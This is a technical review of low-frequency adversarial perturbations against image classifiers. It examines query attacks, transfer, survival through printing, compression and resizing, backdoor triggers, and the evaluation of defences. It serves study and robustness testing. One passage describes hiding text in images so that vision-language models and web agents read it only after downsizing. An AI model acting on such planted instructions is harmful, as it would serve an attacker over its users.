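Part of this saving is unrelated to frequency. The original attack queries the model twice per round, once after adding noise and once after stepping towards the original image. The low-frequency version uses a large, fixed noise step and queries only once. Halving 4,020 queries gives 2,010, so low-frequency noise alone may reduce the number of queries by less than a factor of two.

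The count also seems to omit some queries. To find a suitable r for each image, the attack runs several ratios from 1/4 to 1/32 in parallel and drops the worse half every 500 rounds. Yet Guo and colleagues equate 30,000 queries with 30,000 rounds, which excludes the queries used by the discarded runs. With one run for each of the four ratios, 1,128 rounds would take 3,128 queries, and most of the advantage over 4,020 would disappear. Fixing r beforehand avoids the extra runs but means trading speed against perturbation size. High ratios made fast progress for about 2,500 rounds and then stalled, while low ratios were slower but eventually reached smaller perturbations.

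Guo and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service. In one example, the low-frequency version produced a fairly unobtrusive perturbation within 1,000 queries, while the original attack had not found a small enough one after 8,000. The method can therefore work on a deployed system, but one example isn't enough to tell how often it does.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

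If the model also returns scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES) does this by submitting m noisy copies of the current image z and weighting each noise pattern ηᵢ by the loss ℓ that it produced:

ĝ = (1 / mσ²) Σ ℓ(z + ηᵢ) ηᵢ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The result ĝ approximates the gradient of the average loss around z, and the attacker uses it like an ordinary gradient. If every ηᵢ is low-frequency, ĝ is too.

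Guo and colleagues tested this on targeted attacks with randomly chosen labels and an L-infinity limit of 0.03, keeping half of the frequencies in each direction. Among successful attacks, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444. The success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%, and the average L2 norm hardly changed. This is cleaner evidence than the boundary attack results because only the noise differed.

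Keeping half the frequencies in each direction leaves a quarter of the values to search, so on a linear model it could not cut the number of queries by much more than a factor of four. A smaller r should cut it further, but Guo and colleagues report that NES was not very sensitive to r, so the linear argument probably overstates the benefit of a very small search space.

Query counts are also hard to interpret without the size of the perturbation. AutoZOOM, a competing attack, needed fewer queries on average than low-frequency NES (13,525 versus 17,558), but its perturbations were larger, with an average L2 norm of 26.74 versus 6.92.

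Other query attacks have since used low-frequency search. Guo and colleagues used it again in a 2019 attack based on coordinate descent, which adjusts one coordinate at a time, and the 2026 hard-label attack mentioned at the start also includes a low-frequency step. NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for many recent attacks suggests progress, but it is not directly comparable with the 12,444 above because forcing a chosen label is much harder than causing any error.

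### Why a smooth pattern might transfer

Zhou, Hou and colleagues argue in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* that networks trained on photographs learn filters that average over neighbouring pixels, so fine noise fades as it passes through the layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since fine noise still fools the model it was computed on. The argument also depends on different networks responding similarly to coarse structure and differently to fine detail.

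Position may also affect transfer. Networks resize, pad and pool images differently, so the same pattern lines up differently with their filters. Shifting a wave of period P by one pixel changes it by 2 sin(π/P) times its amplitude. This shift reverses the sign of a wave with a period of 2 pixels, but changes one with a period of 64 pixels by only about 10%.

### The translation-invariant attack

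Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, build tolerance to shifts into the attack. They look for a perturbation r that maximises

Σ wᵢⱼ J(Tᵢⱼ(x + r), y)

where Tᵢⱼ moves the image by i and j pixels and larger shifts get lower weights wᵢⱼ. Shifts of up to 7 pixels each way would require 225 gradients per step. To avoid this, they assume that the gradient at a shifted image equals the gradient at the original. The sum then becomes W∗∇J, a single gradient blurred with the kernel W. In practice the attack is the gradient filtering described earlier, with a Gaussian kernel 15 pixels wide and a standard deviation of about 4.

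The blur appears only if the gradient stays in place while the image moves, and this assumption is questionable. Dong and colleagues support it by showing that the average loss changes little when images move by up to 10 pixels. But if the loss did not depend on position at all, the gradient would move with the image. Shifting each gradient back would then give the original gradient every time, and their sum would contain no blur. The low-pass filter itself may therefore explain the attack's success better than translation invariance does.

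Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on four ordinary ImageNet networks together and tested them on eight defended models, using 1,000 images. They added the blur to three attacks: the one-step gradient-sign attack, a multi-step version with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients, and DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight defended models. The L-infinity limit was 16 grey levels, and the L2 limit corresponded to a root-mean-square change of 10.

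| Attack | L-infinity, no blur | L-infinity, blur | L2, no blur | L2, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 21% | 36% | 21% | 22% |
| Momentum | 46% | 73% | 36% | 54% |
| DIM | 62% | 82% | 50% | 62% |

The paper's headline figure is 82%, but DIM reached 62% without any blur. Blurring helps less under the L2 limit, where it barely improves the one-step attack. The one-step gain under L-infinity can't come from a difference in perturbation energy, because the attack changes almost every value by the full 16 levels with or without blur. Taking the sign of an unblurred gradient may make it rougher, which would give the blur more to correct under L-infinity than under L2.

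### Rewarding low frequencies in the loss

Zhou and colleagues had taken a different route in 2018. They added this term to the loss that the attack maximises:

η Σ |(w∗r)ᵢ|

Here w averages over 3 × 3 pixels and η sets the weight of the term. The term is larger when more of the perturbation remains after averaging. At a limit of 16 grey levels, a constant perturbation contributes 16 per value and a checkerboard contributes 1.8. The term also increases with the size of the perturbation, whatever its shape, so it doesn't measure smoothness alone.

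A second term pushes the network's internal features away from those of the original image. Zhou and colleagues tested the terms separately, with Inception-v3 as the source. The smoothness term alone strengthened the attack against all four adversarially trained networks. Among the ordinary networks, it strengthened the attack against ResNet-v2 but did slightly worse than the basic iterative attack against Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The feature term helped greatly against the ordinary networks and only slightly against the adversarially trained ones.

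The full method reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 22.1%, compared with 67.7% for the basic iterative attack. The separate tests suggest that this difference came from the feature term, so it isn't strong evidence that smoothness helps attacks transfer between undefended models.

### SmoothFool on other models

Dabouei and colleagues tested transfer by scaling each SmoothFool perturbation so that its largest change was 16 grey levels. They also computed universal perturbations under a fixed L-infinity limit. The table shows success rates for different widths of the Gaussian blur.

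| Perturbation | Source | Target | No blur | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per image | VGG16 | ResNet-101 | 12.6% | 15.8% | 20.7% |
| One per image | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | 8.9% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| One per image | ResNet-101 | VGG16 | 15.2% | 17.0% | 19.9% |
| One per image | ResNet-101 | Inception-v3 | 15.0% | 18.8% | 22.5% |
| Universal | VGG16 | ResNet-101 | 64.8% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
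| Universal | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Universal | VGG16 | DenseNet-161 | 52.9% | 57.6% | 55.9% |
| Universal | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 61.6% |

The perturbations for single images transferred better with every increase in blur. Other averaging kernels had a similar effect, and the best transfer result from VGG16 to ResNet-101 was 23.5%.

For universal perturbations, transfer to three of the four networks fell slightly once the blur was wider than 5 pixels, though it stayed above the unblurred level. Dabouei and colleagues explain that smoother perturbations need a larger magnitude, so under a fixed limit on magnitude, more blur must eventually reduce transfer. Transfer to Inception-v3 had not started to fall by a width of 10 pixels.

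### Do smooth perturbations transfer between undefended models?

Smoothing helped on every network in that table, all of which are undefended. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* reports no such gain. Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception-v3, or on a group of three ordinary networks, and used them against NASNet-Large at the same limit of 16 grey levels. Keeping only the 128 lowest of 299 frequencies in each direction did not improve transfer, whether the attack took one step or ten. Smoothing with a Gaussian filter gave the same trend.

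The two studies started from very different attacks. Sharma and colleagues used the momentum attack, which was designed for transfer, while SmoothFool without blur is in effect DeepFool, which was never meant to transfer. Its fooling rate of 8.9% from VGG16 to Inception-v3 is very low. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the basic iterative attack, also computed on VGG16 and limited to 16 grey levels, cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 96.4% to 24.2%, which means it fooled the network on at least about 75% of the images previously classified correctly. The two experiments used different images and different trained copies of the networks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. SmoothFool's results therefore show that blur improves a poor transfer attack but does not make it a good one.

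Scaling to the same L-infinity norm probably also favoured the smooth perturbations. Gaussian white noise over 150,528 values peaks at about 4.6 times its root-mean-square value, and a sine wave at 1.4 times. Scaled to a peak of 16 grey levels, the noise has a root-mean-square change of 3.5 and the wave 11.3. Real perturbations fall between these extremes, but a smooth one will usually have more energy at the same L-infinity norm. Repeating the SmoothFool comparison at equal L2 norm would show how much of the gain comes from this extra energy.

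The choice of target matters as well. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues report transfer from four ordinary networks to six, with a narrower blur kernel of 7 × 7 pixels. Averaging their results by target gives these gains from blurring, in percentage points:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-v1-152 | Inception and ResNet-v2 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 13.5 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| Momentum | 12.9 | 9.9 | 2.4 |
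| DIM | 11.5 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

On VGG-16 and ResNet-v1-152, the blur added about 9 to 13 points to both the strongest and the weakest attack. On the other four networks, the gain was small and disappeared when the attack was strong. SmoothFool tested single-image perturbations on three networks. Two of them, VGG16 and ResNet-101, belong to the families that gained most from the blur, and the third, NASNet, does not.

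Image size could be one reason for this split. VGG-16 and ResNet-v1 normally take images 224 pixels wide, whereas the test images are 299 pixels wide. Shrinking the test images would remove some of the fine detail in an unblurred perturbation. The version of NASNet that Sharma and colleagues attacked takes 331-pixel images, and enlarging an image does not cause that loss.

The findings are compatible because smoothing can improve transfer between undefended models but adds nothing to a good attack against some targets. Sharma and colleagues tested only one undefended target, so their result doesn't rule out a gain on others. A tester should run a strong transfer attack with and without blur, and count an image as vulnerable if either version fools the model.

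### Targeted transfer and newer architectures

Making another model predict a particular wrong label is much harder, and blur alone helps little. *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) compared targeted attacks computed on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121. The momentum attack succeeded on 0.4% of images and the translation-invariant attack on 1.3%. The paper's own method reached 80.1%, against 55.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

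Despite its name, the Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack (LFAA) does not produce smooth perturbations. It blurs the photograph and uses a trained generator to add fine texture typical of the target class. This texture partly replaces the photograph's own detail, within the limit on perturbation size. LFAA's success is therefore evidence for using learned texture and does not support using smooth perturbations.

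All the transfer results above come from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, may respond differently. Recent attacks such as *TESSER*, and the 2026 attack on closed-source models for images and text, combine low-pass filters with other techniques. As with the full method of Zhou and colleagues, the filter's contribution can't be determined from their overall success rates. Measuring it would require running the same attack without the filter, against the same models and at the same L2 norm.

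## Printing, photographing, compressing and resizing the image

The attacks described so far deliver a digital file to the model. In practice, printing, photographing, compressing or resizing often alters the image before the model receives it. These processes all tend to weaken fine detail, which favours smooth patterns. However, a pattern's survival also depends on its strength, and some patterns work only after the processing.

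### Blur from printers and cameras

Printers blur the edges of fine detail and lenses spread each point of light over several pixels, so both act roughly as low-pass filters. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel leaves 29% of the amplitude of a wave with a period of 4 pixels, 73% at 8 pixels and 98% at 32. Photographing the print from farther away loses more detail. If a pattern 400 pixels wide covers only 50 pixels of the photograph, the camera cannot properly record waves with periods shorter than 16 original pixels.

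For this reason, Dabouei and colleagues expected smooth perturbations to survive better, but they never printed or photographed one, so this remains a plausible prediction.

Cameras also adjust exposure and white balance, changing the brightness and colour of the whole picture. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on adversarial perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression disabled more of them. Neither these changes nor printing and photographing the images stopped every attack. Perturbations from the one-step attack survived best, and those from an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class survived worst. These attacks had no smoothness constraint. Brightness and colour changes could disable more very smooth perturbations than blur, noise or compression do, because white balance corrects faint colour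 casts.

### Total variation in printed attacks

A 2016 paper on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues introduced total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, to physical attacks. They printed colourful eyeglass frames that made a recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Their attack added a total variation penalty to the classification loss so that the pattern would print and photograph better. It also penalised colours that the printer could not reproduce, and optimised the pattern over several photographs of the wearer. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* later used the same kind of penalty for stickers on stop signs.

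According to Dabouei and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues showed that smoothness makes perturbations more effective in the real world. The success of the eyeglass frames alone would not establish this, since the colour penalty or the use of several photographs could also explain it. Isolating the smoothness term would require optimising one set of frames with it and one without, then printing and photographing both under the same conditions. The two sets should also have similar contrast, because making a pattern fainter also lowers its total variation. SmoothFool does not provide this comparison, because its penalty attack, though based on the eyeglass method, was tested only digitally.

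### One JPEG block

JPEG cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and computes the DCT of each. It then divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, so a coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. Decompression multiplies the whole numbers by their step sizes, which leaves those coefficients at zero. The steps are generally larger for higher frequencies and lower quality settings.

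Suppose an attacker adds 20 to one coefficient of a flat grey block, which produces a root-mean-square change of 2.5 grey levels per pixel. The table compares the slowest horizontal wave, which has a period of 16 pixels, with the finest diagonal pattern. Both use the standard JPEG quantization table for brightness, scaled as common JPEG software scales it.

| JPEG quality | Step, slow wave | Slow wave afterwards | Step, fine pattern | Fine pattern afterwards |
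|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 75 | 6 | 18 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 | 99 | 0 |

The slow wave survives compression at every quality setting, while the fine pattern survives at quality 90 but vanishes at 75. In a textured block, the outcome also depends on the image. If the fine coefficient is already 35, compression at quality 50 rounds it to 0. If the attacker adds 20, the coefficient becomes 55, which rounds up to 99, so compression makes the change about five times as large.

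A strong fine pattern can also survive in a flat block. A checkerboard that changes pixels by ±10 grey levels has a coefficient of about 66 at the finest frequency, which JPEG at quality 50 also rounds up to 99. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard as a backdoor trigger because natural images contain little energy at that frequency. With a limit of 10/255 and 20 altered but correctly labelled training images, the trigger succeeded on 95.72% of CIFAR-10 test images. The calculation suggests that JPEG at quality 50 would not reliably remove such a trigger, even though the pattern is as rough as possible.

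Very smooth patterns mostly change each block's average brightness, which JPEG compression at quality 50 rounds to the nearest multiple of 2 grey levels. A smooth pattern of 8 grey levels loses little, but one of half a grey level may disappear from flat areas.

### Resizing and aliasing

*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) studies perturbations that photographers add to their pictures to disrupt AI editing. It models downsizing as a low-pass filter followed by decimation, which divides the width and height by a factor s. In the study's setting, s is between 1.7 and 7.1 for a 12-megapixel photo. When s is 7.1, only waves with a period longer than about 14 original pixels can survive.

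Some resizing routines omit the low-pass filter, so fine detail reappears as a coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. For example, keeping every fourth pixel of a wave with a period of 5 pixels gives samples that look like a wave with a period of 20 original pixels.

TechTalks' *Image-scaling attacks highlight dangers of adversarial machine learning* (2020) explains that most resizing methods give more weight to pixels near the middle of each source block, so an attacker can concentrate the changes there. In the extreme case of nearest-neighbour downsizing by a factor of 4, only one pixel in 16 reaches the small image, and an attacker who changes those pixels controls the model's entire input. Resizing therefore defends reliably against fine detail only if the routine filters the image properly first.

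### How triggers survive

In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for a trigger made of three DCT frequencies, once among the low frequencies and once across the whole spectrum, with otherwise identical settings. They also tested the BadNets patch and FTrojan, an attack that alters fixed middle and high frequencies. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 after processing the test images. The last column gives the clean accuracy of the model with the low-frequency trigger.

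| Processing | Patch | FTrojan | Full-spectrum search | Low-frequency search | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 92.9% |
| Gaussian filter, 3 × 3 | 15.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 98.5% | 72.2% |
| Gaussian filter, 5 × 5 | 6.9% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 97.3% | 53.5% |
| Wiener filter, 5 × 5 | 90.8% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 95.7% | 52.0% |
| BM3D denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 94.1% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 98.0% | 86.7% |
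| JPEG, quality 90 | 97.9% | 9.4% | 9.5% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 92.6% | 8.6% | 8.5% | 75.9% | 76.2% |

The two searches differ only in the frequencies allowed, so the gap between 97.3% and 3.6% under the wider Gaussian filter is good evidence that low frequencies help a trigger survive. But the search is random, and repeating it would show how much the result varies. The filter is of little use as a defence because it cuts clean accuracy to 53.5%.

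The patch survived JPEG better than the low-frequency trigger, probably because it changes the pixels it covers by much more. The low-frequency trigger changes pixels by only about 1.6 grey levels on average, based on the image-quality scores that Qiao and colleagues report. If one coefficient held all of the trigger's energy in a block, its size would be about 12, close to the rounding step for low frequencies at quality 50.

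Brightness rounding does not explain the loss at quality 90, where the rounding steps are only 2 or 3. The low-frequency model's clean accuracy fell to 82.7% at that quality, while the other three models stayed near 89%, so the model itself may be sensitive to JPEG compression, regardless of the trigger.

Average success rates can hide differences between preprocessing operations. The low-frequency trigger in the table averages 94.1% over the eight operations tested, yet it fails on about a quarter of images at JPEG quality 50. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) reports 90.23% robustness to preprocessing for another low-frequency trigger.

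Attackers can also design triggers for a particular codec. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) covers invisible triggers that fail after compression and ways to adapt them to survive it.

### Whether preprocessing stops adversarial perturbations

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG compression almost completely restored the model's confidence in the original label when the perturbation was small. At perturbation limits of 5 and 10 grey levels, compression recovered too little accuracy to be a practical defence. The images remained adversarial when the compression was replaced with noise that had the same distribution of values as JPEG's changes but not their spatial arrangement, so JPEG does more than add random noise.

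*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) proposed several defences, including JPEG compression at quality 75 and reducing the image's total variation. Reducing total variation should remove noise but leave a slow gradient largely intact. Another defence reduces each colour channel to 3 bits, or steps of about 36 grey levels. This rounds each pixel separately, so it does not specifically target high frequencies. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes the gains from standard codecs in early work as modest and notes that compression artefacts can themselves cause problems for the classifier.

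Recent attacks show the same dependence on strength and on what the attacker knows. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that locate the place to click in a screenshot. In tests where the attacker did not know about the processing, JPEG at quality 75 or a light blur cut the attack's success from 75.07% to below 21% on one model and from 72.93% to below 17% on another. Blur lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points on one model and 3.4 on the other, and JPEG lowered it by 0.8 and 5.0 points.

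*DRIFT* (2026) tests an adversarial patch against models that control a robot, using four groups of simulated tasks. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. When the attacker knew about the compression and included JPEG in the optimisation, the rate recovered to 28.7%, still far below the level without compression. On the group of long tasks, the patch optimised without JPEG kept a success rate of 16–21% even at quality 10.

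Heavier compression can also harm the system it is meant to protect. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved the performance of attacked detectors, but with stronger compression the harm outweighed this benefit.

These experiments vary the processing but not the frequency of the perturbation, so they do not measure how much smoothness helps. They also show that a drop in the success of an attack that was not designed to withstand the processing is weak evidence of protection. Together with the trigger results, they give little reason to rely on blur or compression against a reasonably strong smooth pattern.

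### Images that become adversarial after processing

Some attacks work only once the system has processed the image. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes images that stay harmless until scaling or JPEG compression activates them. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes an attack that hides text in 512 × 512 images so that vision-language models recover it only after downsizing.

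Across 300 images and four models, the average success rate of the hidden text fell from about 59% at a width of 64 pixels to 18% at 128. At 224 and 336 pixels, it was at most 10.7% for every model. The attack is therefore mainly a risk for systems that shrink images severely, though images designed for a larger width might succeed more often at that width.

A single perturbation can also produce different labels depending on the settings of the image transformation. *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows this for scaling, blur, JPEG compression and gamma correction, which changes brightness nonlinearly. The attack's loss was more sensitive to scale and JPEG quality than to the amount of blur, so a test with widely spaced scales or JPEG qualities could miss a setting where the attack works.

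*Adversarial examples in the physical world* measures how well attacks survive processing by the destruction rate, a common measure defined as the share of adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after processing. This rate leaves out images that were harmless before processing, so it misses attacks that take effect only afterward. Testers should therefore also report the success rate over all attacked images after processing.

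### Testing a deployed system

The test should run the system's own preprocessing code, with the same resizing method, order of operations and rounding to 8-bit values. Two bilinear resizing routines may differ in whether they filter the image first. If the attacker would not know the exact routine, the tester can follow *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, which optimises over randomly chosen resizing kernels and evaluates on one left out of the optimisation.

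An attacker may also be able to alter the image after it has been compressed, in which case the compression cannot remove the perturbation. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that such perturbations are more effective at the same nominal size. A system that accepts already compressed files needs to be tested against them.

A reasonable range for JPEG quality is 95 down to 30, with clean accuracy reported at each level. The attacks should include smooth and rough patterns of equal L2 norm, and an adaptive attack that optimises through the whole chain. JPEG's rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the adaptive attack needs a differentiable approximation of the rounding to compute gradients. The tester must still measure success with the real codec.

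A physical test needs repeated photographs from different distances and angles, under different lighting and preferably with more than one camera. Photographing unaltered prints under the same conditions shows how many errors come from printing and photography alone. If none of 20 independent photographs fools the model, the true success rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Twenty frames from one short video provide much less evidence, because they share nearly the same view and lighting.

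## Testing whether a defended model withstands smooth perturbations

Blur and compression give little protection against a reasonably strong smooth pattern. Other defences retrain the classifier on perturbed images, or use a trained model to rebuild the input before classifying it. Researchers usually measure the robustness of these defences with attacks that don't restrict frequency. A perfect attack of this kind would find every smooth perturbation that works, but real attacks can miss some, so a defence may look strong only because the attack searched the low frequencies badly.

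### Four masks with equal numbers of coefficients

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker investigated why low-frequency attacks had worked so well against defended models. Confining an attack to low frequencies removes fine detail from the perturbation and leaves far fewer values to optimise, and either change could explain the attacks' success.

To tell them apart, they built four masks that keep equal numbers of DCT coefficients. An image 299 pixels wide has 89,401 coefficients per colour channel. The low mask keeps the n lowest frequencies in each direction, which for n = 128 means 16,384 coefficients, or 18.3%. The high mask keeps the same number of the highest-frequency coefficients, roughly the 29 highest rows and columns. The middle mask removes equal numbers of coefficients from the bottom and the top, and the random mask keeps rows and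 columns chosen at random, with results averaged over three draws. As noted earlier, the low mask always did best, and the other three generally made the attack worse than no mask. If a smaller search were the whole explanation, all four masks would have helped about equally.

The middle mask covers fairly high frequencies. A two-dimensional transform has many more high-frequency coefficients than low-frequency ones, so at n = 128 the middle band by coefficient count runs from about the 191st to the 230th of 299 frequencies. The comparison therefore shows that low frequencies outperform fairly high ones, but it gives less information about frequencies just above the cutoff.

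Sharma and colleagues tested cutoffs of 256, 128, 64 and 32 on 1,000 images, using the momentum attack. They used an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and one or ten steps when any wrong label counted as success, and a limit of 32/255 and ten steps when the attack had to produce a particular label.

### Results on defended ImageNet networks

The main target was an Inception-ResNet-v2 network with ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other networks to the training data. Sharma and colleagues attacked the network alone and with the input-processing step from each of the top four defences in the 2017 NeurIPS competition placed in front of it. The winning team used a neural denoiser, trained to make the classifier respond to a denoised image as it would to the clean one. The other three steps were random resizing and padding; a set of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations;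 and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

To test these four defences, the attacker computed each perturbation on the undefended network and then submitted it to the defended one. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unconstrained ones in every setting. They succeeded as often against the winning denoiser as with no denoiser, even when the attacker needed one particular label out of 1,000.

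Results were similar for transferred perturbations. Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on four sets of source models and tested them on the bare network and its four defended versions, for 20 combinations. Restricting the perturbations to low frequencies clearly raised the average success rate when any wrong label counted as a success. Targeted attacks failed to transfer with or without the restriction.

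Restricting perturbations to low frequencies brought no gain against ordinarily trained networks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies, and that defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

That conclusion needs qualification. The undefended comparison model, NASNet, has a different architecture from the defended network, which could explain part of any similarity or difference between them. An ordinarily trained Inception-ResNet-v2 would have been a better control. The defended network also had little white-box robustness, since ten steps of the unconstrained attack consistently succeeded against it. Its apparent strength was in resisting weaker attacks and transferred ones.

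Finally, the attacks on the four processing steps were not adaptive. An attacker who computed gradients through the denoiser might have defeated it with fine noise too. The experiment therefore shows that the steps fail against smooth patterns, but not how much an informed attacker would gain from using them.

### The CIFAR-10 exception

The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked a network adversarially trained with PGD, using ten steps, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 1,000 test images. The table gives success rates for the low mask.

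| Frequencies kept in each direction | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

Perturbations computed on an ordinary network had a success rate of 14.4% against the attacked network at every cutoff except the lowest, where it was 14.0%. The attacked network mislabels 12.9% of clean test images, and the nearly constant success rate suggests that those images are included in it. If so, the perturbations caused almost no additional errors.

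The decline in the white-box column is expected, because a narrower search can't beat a good wide one. The decline in transfer from the adversarially trained network is more informative, because it wasn't guaranteed. Even with very smooth patterns, limited to four frequencies in each direction, the attacker controls 48 of 3,072 values and still reaches about half the white-box success rate of the unrestricted attack.

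Sharma and colleagues attribute the exception to image size, arguing that 32 × 32 pixels leave too little room for a varied frequency spectrum. But the CIFAR-10 network was also trained on multi-step attacks against itself, whereas the ImageNet network was trained on perturbations generated using other models. The difference in image size or the difference in training could explain the result.

### SmoothFool against six defences

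SmoothFool's results appear at first to contradict the CIFAR-10 table. Dabouei and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under six defences and found that smoother perturbations succeeded more often. The table gives success rates, with SmoothFool run at blur widths of 1, 3 and 5 pixels.

| Defence | DeepFool | Iterative gradient sign | Colour shift | Width 1 | Width 3 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
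| Training on one-step attacks | 15.6% | 32.6% | 64.5% | 58.6% | 70.7% | 78.0% |
| Training on PGD attacks | 12.3% | 21.0% | 61.4% | 57.2% | 67.3% | 72.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 14.0% | 18.7% | 62.2% | 54.5% | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| Training on SmoothFool, width 1 | 37.2% | 22.8% | 21.0% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 53.4% |
| Guided denoiser | 11.2% | 9.3% | 46.9% | 43.7% | 57.2% | 66.2% |
| MagNet | 8.9% | 10.7% | 25.1% | 46.4% | 65.5% | 52.6% |

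The guided denoiser won the 2017 competition. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild an image, to move inputs closer to natural images.

Against the PGD-trained network, DeepFool succeeded on 12.3% of images and SmoothFool with the widest blur succeeded on 72.8%. The whole gap can't be credited to smoothness, because the perturbations also differ in size. On the undefended ResNet-18, SmoothFool's perturbations at width 2 were three to eight times as large as DeepFool's, depending on how far the reported norms can be trusted. The norm also grows with the blur, so the rise from 57.2% to 72.8% in the same row confounds smoothness with size.

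The attacks also used no information about the defences, so this is in effect a transfer test from the undefended network. DeepFool is badly suited to such a test because it stops as soon as the attacked network changes its label, with no extra margin to fool a network whose decision boundary lies elsewhere. Its 12.3% might not reflect any successful attacks. PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks commonly mislabel about 13% of clean images, so if the test included images that the undefended network classified correctly but the defended one did not, ordinary errors could account for nearly all of the 12.3%.

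Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, gave all attacks the same L-infinity limit and computed their white-box attacks on the defended network itself. Here, smoothness did not make the attacks more effective on CIFAR-10. The two studies are compatible. Large smooth perturbations can get past these defences, but nobody has shown that they work better than noisy ones of equal size.

MagNet is the only defence that did better against a blur width of 5 than against a width of 3. Dabouei and colleagues suggest that the widest blur makes the perturbation large enough to push the image away from the natural images MagNet has learned.

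### Fourier heat maps and image corruptions

Adversarial training could plausibly leave a model vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, and Yin and colleagues examined this without running a low-frequency attack. For each spatial frequency, they added a single wave of fixed L2 norm to test images and measured the network's error rate. They plotted the error rates by frequency as a Fourier heat map. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 images and a norm of 4. Even when spread over all three colour channels, this is a root-mean-square change of 18 grey levels, so the test concerns large changes.

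The ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on images with Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. Noise training had the same effect on ImageNet.

Yin and colleagues then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of standard image corruptions. Noise has more of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low frequencies. The table gives accuracy for some of the corruptions, averaged over five severity levels.

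| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise added | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Their explanation is that noise and adversarial training make a network rely on coarse structure instead of fine detail, and that fog and low contrast disturb this structure. They tested this by training a network with a low-pass filter on its input. Its accuracy fell to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast, and rose to 89.3% on Gaussian blur.

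The evidence on adversarial training is more mixed than the averages suggest, because the adversarially trained network was already nine points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images. Fog reduced its accuracy by 14.6 points from its own clean accuracy, against 6.3 for the ordinary network, so it was less robust to fog. Contrast reduced its accuracy by 10.3 points, against 14.0 for the ordinary network, so its lower score on contrast comes entirely from its lower clean accuracy. However, Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training cut accuracy at the most severe contrast level from 85.66% to 55.29%, so the average may hide damage at that level. The evidence is clearer for noise training, where the network lost 21.8 points on fog and 36.7 on contrast.

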